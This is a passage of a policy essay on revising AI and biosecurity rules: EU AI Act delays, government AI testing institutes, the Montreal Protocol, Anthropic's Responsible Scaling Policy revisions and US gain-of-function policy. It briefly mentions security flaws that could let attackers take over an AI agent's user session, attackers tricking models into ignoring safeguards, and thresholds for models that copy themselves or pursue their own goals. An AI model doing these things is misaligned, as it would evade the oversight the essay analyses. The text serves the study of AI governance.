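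The review found one gap in the Act's bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Seven weeks later, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which bans both kinds of system from 2 December 2026. They had been negotiating the law since the previous November, mainly for other reasons, so the review probably supported the ban more than it caused it. If they had not already been negotiating a law, it might have taken them years to act on the same finding.

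The Omnibus mostly postponed rules. Those for high-risk uses, due to start on 2 August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The preamble to the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that companies need and the national authorities. The regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", a term that helps determine which systems count as high-risk.

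The delay was a response to evidence about the state of the preparations, not about how dangerous the systems are. It will also weaken later reviews, because the Omnibus did not change their dates. By August 2028 the Commission will have eight months' experience of the rules for high-risk uses and none of the rules for regulated products, which start to apply on the day the review is due.

The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, but it has moved more slowly on this. In July 2025 it was planning to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for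 2026 (LexisNexis (2026), in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Yet in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Omnibus didn't change the threshold either.

The EU completed the Omnibus, a full legislative amendment, in eight months, while the revision of the threshold was still pending after nine. The revision needed no legislation, so a lack of legal authority clearly does not explain the delay. The Omnibus had a deadline, because the high-risk rules would otherwise have taken effect six days after it came into force. No comparable deadline forces the Commission to decide about the threshold. Lobbying played a part in both.

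The right threshold is also hard to determine. If the computing power used to train the largest models has kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest models of 2026 used 64 to 125 times as much as those of 2023, when negotiators settled on the threshold. That suggests raising it. But *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* points out that many recent gains came from methods applied after the main training, or from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule based only on the scale of training will miss some of those gains at any threshold. The Commission may add other measures, such as benchmark scores, which would probably improve the rule more than changing the threshold would.

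### The government bodies that test AI models

A legislature can lower a threshold quickly, but someone then has to examine the additional models it covers. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If 50 models counted as posing systemic risk, the unit would have less than one person per model.

| Body | Resources | Powers | Access to models |
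|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Founded without any power to compel companies | By agreement, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Roughly a tenth of the British institute's funding | Not a regulator; relies on the White House and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release, under an executive order of June 2026 |
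| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July 2026 | Can demand information and corrections, restrict a model and fine its developer | A legal right to evaluate models |

The EU has the most legal power and the fewest testers, the reverse of the British institute. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Draft rules for examining a model cover its programming interface, weights and source code (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

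Voluntary access can work well while both sides want it. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A formal investigation is unlikely to have been faster. But a company can narrow or end voluntary access when the results become embarrassing, and an agency that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

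The American arrangement is the hardest to classify. CAISI's findings can now delay a release, but its place in government still depends on decisions a president can reverse. This allows for speed but makes CAISI somewhat less independent.

The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and it lets the office hire outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules on certain AI systems. It doesn't specify an amount, though, and skilled evaluators are scarce whatever the budget. More staff would probably do the EU more good at the moment than more powers, while Britain needs legal backing for the access it already has.

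### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best example of planned adaptation between countries. Its first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. Scientists soon concluded this was far too little. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs in those countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

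Two provisions let them move this fast. At least every four years, expert panels assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and performance of substitutes. Governments can then "adjust" the timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers. They aim for consensus, but the treaty allows a two-thirds vote if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member about six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

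Institutions need a way to make revised rules bind members that object. Members of the International Whaling Commission can change their rules by vote, but any country that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the list, a limit they share with the Commission's delegated acts. Adding a new group requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. For example, many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Governments adopted an amendment adding hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

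The procedure needed favourable conditions to work. A few large companies made most CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was expensive. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to pay for the change. The technical panels included engineers from industry, who knew which substitutes worked.

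Anyone with the right instruments could also check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The harm was also gradual enough that a weak start could be corrected, since CFCs slowly disappear from the atmosphere and the ozone layer is recovering.

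AI meets some of these conditions. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could restrict trade in them as they did with CFCs. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, already does part of the work of an assessment panel, though no treaty gives governments an occasion to act on it. But a dangerous capability has no substitute when it is also the useful one. For example, a model that finds security flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Nobody can measure an AI system's danger the way they can measure CFCs in the air. Governments also want the most capable systems for their armed forces, whereas hardly any had a strategic interest in aerosol products such as hairspray.

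A treaty with assessments every four years would also adapt too slowly for AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that public bodies review their AI arrangements every three or six months. Such a treaty would need a standing committee that could adjust a threshold between meetings, but governments are much less likely to accept binding decisions from a committee when the subject is military power.

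The main gap in biotechnology is verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a small laboratory leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Mirror bacteria are easier to regulate in one respect, because no industry yet depends on them and nobody would need compensation. A treaty could ban the organism outright and use adjustments to change the limits on mirror components. If it listed only particular molecules, however, covering a new route to the same organism would require an amendment.

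### States with little capacity

Even rich countries struggle to staff such a system. EU member states had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for supervising the AI Act, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so. A government with a handful of technical specialists can't run evaluations, set triggers and reopen its rules every year.

A simple fixed rule requires much less of an agency than an adaptive one. A customs officer can enforce a ban on importing a listed organism with only the list. An adaptive rule may even be more dangerous than a fixed one if the agency can relax a limit but can't assess the evidence, because the agency then has to rely on whatever the applicant provides.

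How long the fixed rule stays effective depends on how fast the technology changes. Suppose it prevents 60 per cent of the harm in its first year and loses 5 percentage points each year after that. An adaptive rule prevents 70 per cent if the agency copes with it and 30 per cent if it doesn't. Over five years the fixed rule prevents 50 per cent on average, so the adaptive rule is better only if the agency has more than a 50 per cent chance of coping. Over ten years the fixed rule's average drops to 37.5 per cent, and a 19 per cent chance is enough. If the technology changed more slowly and the fixed rule lost only 1 point a year, the agency would need a 64 per cent chance of coping even over ten years. Fixed rules therefore suit weak institutions best when the technology changes slowly or the rule is temporary.

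A government can also rely on outside capacity. Many countries with small medicines agencies use the World Health Organization's assessments of drugs and vaccines, and the Montreal Protocol's fund pays for ozone offices in developing countries. Similarly, a small state could allow public services to use only those AI models that a larger country's institute has tested. The list of tested models could then change without an amendment to the rule. But the state would inherit the larger country's mistakes and priorities, and its constitution might not let a foreign body decide what its law covers. For hazardous systems, permission should lapse if the institute stops publishing the list.

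Borrowing research from other countries matters most where one careless laboratory could endanger everyone. An interviewee told Nathan and Hyams that strict rules in one country may encourage businesses to move to another without them. For something like mirror bacteria, a simple prohibition that every government can enforce would protect people better than a sophisticated system that only a dozen governments can run. The countries with laboratories and money could do the research and tell the others when the evidence justified changing the rule.

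## Rules revised under pressure

An institution that can revise its rules quickly in response to new evidence can also do so when somebody powerful wants them changed. Critics therefore object that such rules are easy to weaken.

One danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because firms know more about their products than officials do and can afford to attend every hearing. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that most expertise on generative AI is already in companies, partly because few universities can afford the computing power. Each review of an adaptive rule gives firms another chance to use these advantages.

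More frequent reviews are not necessarily worse, though. Suppose that at each review lobbyists have a 10 per cent chance of weakening a sound rule, and the public has a 30 per cent chance of getting a weakened rule restored. In the long run the rule is weak 25 per cent of the time, however often it is reviewed. Weak spells last about 3 years on average with annual reviews and about 17 with five-yearly reviews, but they are more frequent with annual reviews. The share of time the rule is weak falls only if it becomes harder to weaken the rule without justification or easier to restore it.

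The commitment problem arises when people promise to do something costly later but keep the power to change the promise. Suppose an AI company promises to stop if its models reach a dangerous threshold. If breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust, it has a financial reason to keep the promise only if stopping would cost less than that. As its models become more valuable, stopping costs more, so the company is most likely to rewrite the promise just as the threshold gets near. Rivals and governments who foresee this will not rely on the promise.

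Firms have the opposite worry, that they cannot plan if the rules keep changing. Reuel and Undheim call this regulatory uncertainty and cite research suggesting that it typically helps the first company to market with a drug, but later entrants with medical devices. Oye observed that many firms also expect revisions only to make rules stricter.

Reuel and Undheim list two further weaknesses of adaptive AI governance. Fast changes may leave loopholes that nobody oversees and too little time for thorough analysis. They suggest outside review boards, set periods for analysis and consultation, regular review dates and pilot schemes. When they discuss regulatory capture, they offer no comparable fix and instead consider whether AI systems might one day influence their own regulation.

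### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety policy is a severe test of these worries, because the company writes the rule, measures the indicator and pays for compliance. The first version, which Anthropic (2023) presented as a public commitment, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous microbes. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own.

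Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. It also promised to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

The company has revised the policy eight times since. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of July 2026, and the last column is a judgement.

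| Version | What became looser | What became stricter | Likely main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent testing and fewer fixed test methods | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Experience with testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Experience, and perhaps the approach of ASL-3 |
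| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing | The approach of ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Regular reports on overall risk | Competition, politics and feasibility |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive fully unredacted reports | A trust that oversees the company can request outside review | Experience and readers' comments |

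The 2024 revision responded mostly to evidence about testing rather than about danger. Anthropic (2026) records that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It concluded that a three-month cycle led to rushed work, so it moved to six months. The rushed work showed the lack of depth that Reuel and Undheim warn about, and slowing down was a sensible response.

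The same revision widened an escape clause, which the changelog does not mention. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy had allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

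In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, noticed that Anthropic had originally promised to have tests for ASL-4 by then. Anthropic had dropped that promise in March, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups.

About a week before the release, the company also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The argument may be right, but the change closely fits the commitment problem, because the company relied on no new evidence and made the change just as the requirement was about to apply.

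### The end of the unilateral pause

The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections. It will delay development of a highly capable model if it clearly leads the field, or if all its relevant competitors can show that their own models are safe and it cannot yet do the same. Otherwise, it may pause but has not promised to. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

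Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that found protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

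Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below those thresholds, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model had reached a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The rewrite removed the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so this model did not cause the change, but the change came when the old rule was close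 to taking effect.

Competition explains the decision better than pressure from the Pentagon does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the decision as following pressure from the Pentagon, which was in dispute with the company, but that pressure explains little because staff had been reading drafts for at least three months.

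Evidence about what Anthropic could measure and achieve influenced the rewrite. The company had not found that powerful models were safer than it thought in 2023. Its argument for continuing is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. This assumes that rivals would carry on and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The first assumption is very likely true. The second may be, but the company has too much at stake to judge it impartially.

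### What the critics say

Few of the critics think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had once promised to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting the change before it broke the promise in practice, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic had encouraged this reading in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government proposals, which called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

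Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the commitments had also helped the company argue for voluntary measures when governments might have considered stricter laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that staff had made the commitments sound firmer than they should have, but said the purpose was to show that such rules worked, which would make them easier to put into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, commitments that the company could rewrite may have been worse than none, because they took the place of a binding law. Neither offers much evidence about what governments would have done without the commitments.

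Williams and Freund were critics at first but came to support the new policy on balance. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest account of Anthropic's plans to a commitment it would not keep. They also value the risk reports, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They still worry that other companies, many of which copied the original policy, will drop their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

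Chris Painter, director of the AI evaluation group METR, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Replacing a threshold with a general assessment does carry this risk, but a threshold that nobody can measure doesn't reliably set off an alarm either.

### American rules on making viruses more dangerous

The US government's rules on research that makes viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, have changed direction several times since 2014. In this case the government decided on the changes, and the researchers who had to comply could not rewrite the rules.

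In October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. That summer, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had possibly been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both accidents were new evidence that containment fails even in good laboratories, although neither involved an enhanced virus. Public alarm and the existing dispute over bird flu research led the government to act.

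The government then commissioned a large study of the risks and benefits, and its biosecurity advisers recommended special review for a small class of the riskiest experiments. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments case by case, and NIH lifted the pause. Of the four changes, this is the clearest loosening and the one backed by the most analysis, although the study could not determine how likely an accident was because records of laboratory accidents were poor.

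The framework turned out to be narrow. The agencies that funded the research decided which proposals to refer, and they referred only a handful. An agency that wants its projects to succeed has a reason to interpret the criteria generously, so the arrangement was open to capture even if everyone acted in good faith. In 2023 Congress's auditors found the criteria too vague.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that covered many more pathogens than the old framework and required research institutions to screen their own projects first. The change was prompted partly by experience with the old framework and partly by politics, because the argument over whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory had turned an obscure funding rule into a national issue. That argument remained unresolved, so it was more a motive for stricter rules than evidence for them.

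The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the new policy was complete. The presidency had changed hands in the intervening year, but no major finding about the experiments had appeared. Officials had to start revising or replacing the 2024 policy before anyone could learn how well it worked.

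The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy. The order sets no end date for the pause, so any delay in writing the new policy keeps the strictest rule in force. The order also requires the new policy to provide for review at least every four years, which would count as planned adaptation if someone also collected the evidence.

This record supports the firms' worry about planning. A virologist who started a five-year project in 2013 would have seen the rules change twice before it ended, and so would one who started in 2022. The record also partly supports the fear that rules only tighten, since three of the four changes made them stricter.

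Anthropic's policy mostly moved the other way, probably because a company bears the burden of its own restrictions, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Politicians and FDA staff, by contrast, have more to fear from allowing something harmful than from blocking something useful. Knowing what the people revising a rule stand to lose therefore helps predict which way it will drift.

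### Safeguards against unjustified changes

Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" without making every change hard. Five safeguards might help, and governments or companies have tried some form of each.

The least demanding option is to publish the reasons for every change. Anthropic does this, but it left the wider escape clause out of its changelog, which shows that a company can omit what matters most. The duty is stronger when a court can enforce it. In 1981 the US highway safety agency repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal in 1983 because the agency had not properly explained why it did not just require airbags. Courts can check whether a reason is adequate, but they are slow, and they cannot do this for a company's voluntary policy.

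A legislature can also demand stronger evidence for loosening a rule than for tightening it. The US Clean Water Act generally forbids regulators to weaken the limits in a pollution permit when they renew it, with exceptions that include new information. This asymmetry makes sense when wrongly lifting a restriction would do more harm than wrongly keeping it. If it would do 20 times as much harm, a regulator should lift the restriction only if the probability of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Loosening then requires about 95 per cent confidence that the activity is safe, while a probability of danger just over 5 per cent is enough to justify tightening.

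The drawback is that mistaken restrictions last longer. That matters most where officials already lean towards caution, as they may with virus research. A precise definition of the dangerous experiments would help by exempting ordinary vaccine work from the higher burden of proof.

Independent reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a change. Examples include the scientific committee that examines American air quality standards and the biosecurity advisers who worked on the 2017 framework, although both only advise. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. Karnofsky admits that such people are hard to find, since many employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and may donate to the organisations that could do the reviews.

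The bigger gap is that outside reviews cover Anthropic's risk reports but not changes to the policy itself. The company must commission a review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up AI research and also leaves out important information. The board approves policy changes after consulting the trust, so no outside body can stop the company from loosening its own rules. Giving the trust a veto over loosening them would be a modest reform, and it would address the commitment problem much more directly than another report would.

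For the worst outcomes, a fixed limit may be better than any procedure for revision. Since the 1980s, governments have agreed through the World Health Organization to keep the smallpox virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. They have repeatedly postponed destroying the stocks, but the limit on who may hold them has lasted, despite lapses such as the forgotten vials at NIH. Anthropic's promise to pause was meant to work in a similar way and lasted less than three years. The main difference is that Anthropic's own board could rewrite its policy, which no single laboratory can do to the smallpox agreement.

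The last safeguard is a delay before a loosened rule takes effect. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so members cannot remove a limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has no comparable delay, since it can publish a new version of its policy on the day that version takes effect.

A delay before a rule can be loosened helps only if it is longer than the warning decision-makers get. If a company can see six months ahead that a model will cross a threshold, a three-month delay still leaves it time to rewrite the rule. With a twelve-month delay, it would have to decide before it knew whether it needed the looser rule. Stricter rules could still take effect at once. However, a restriction that turned out to be pointless would last another year, and a company with rivals a few months behind would be unlikely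 to accept that alone, though a law could impose the same delay on all of them.
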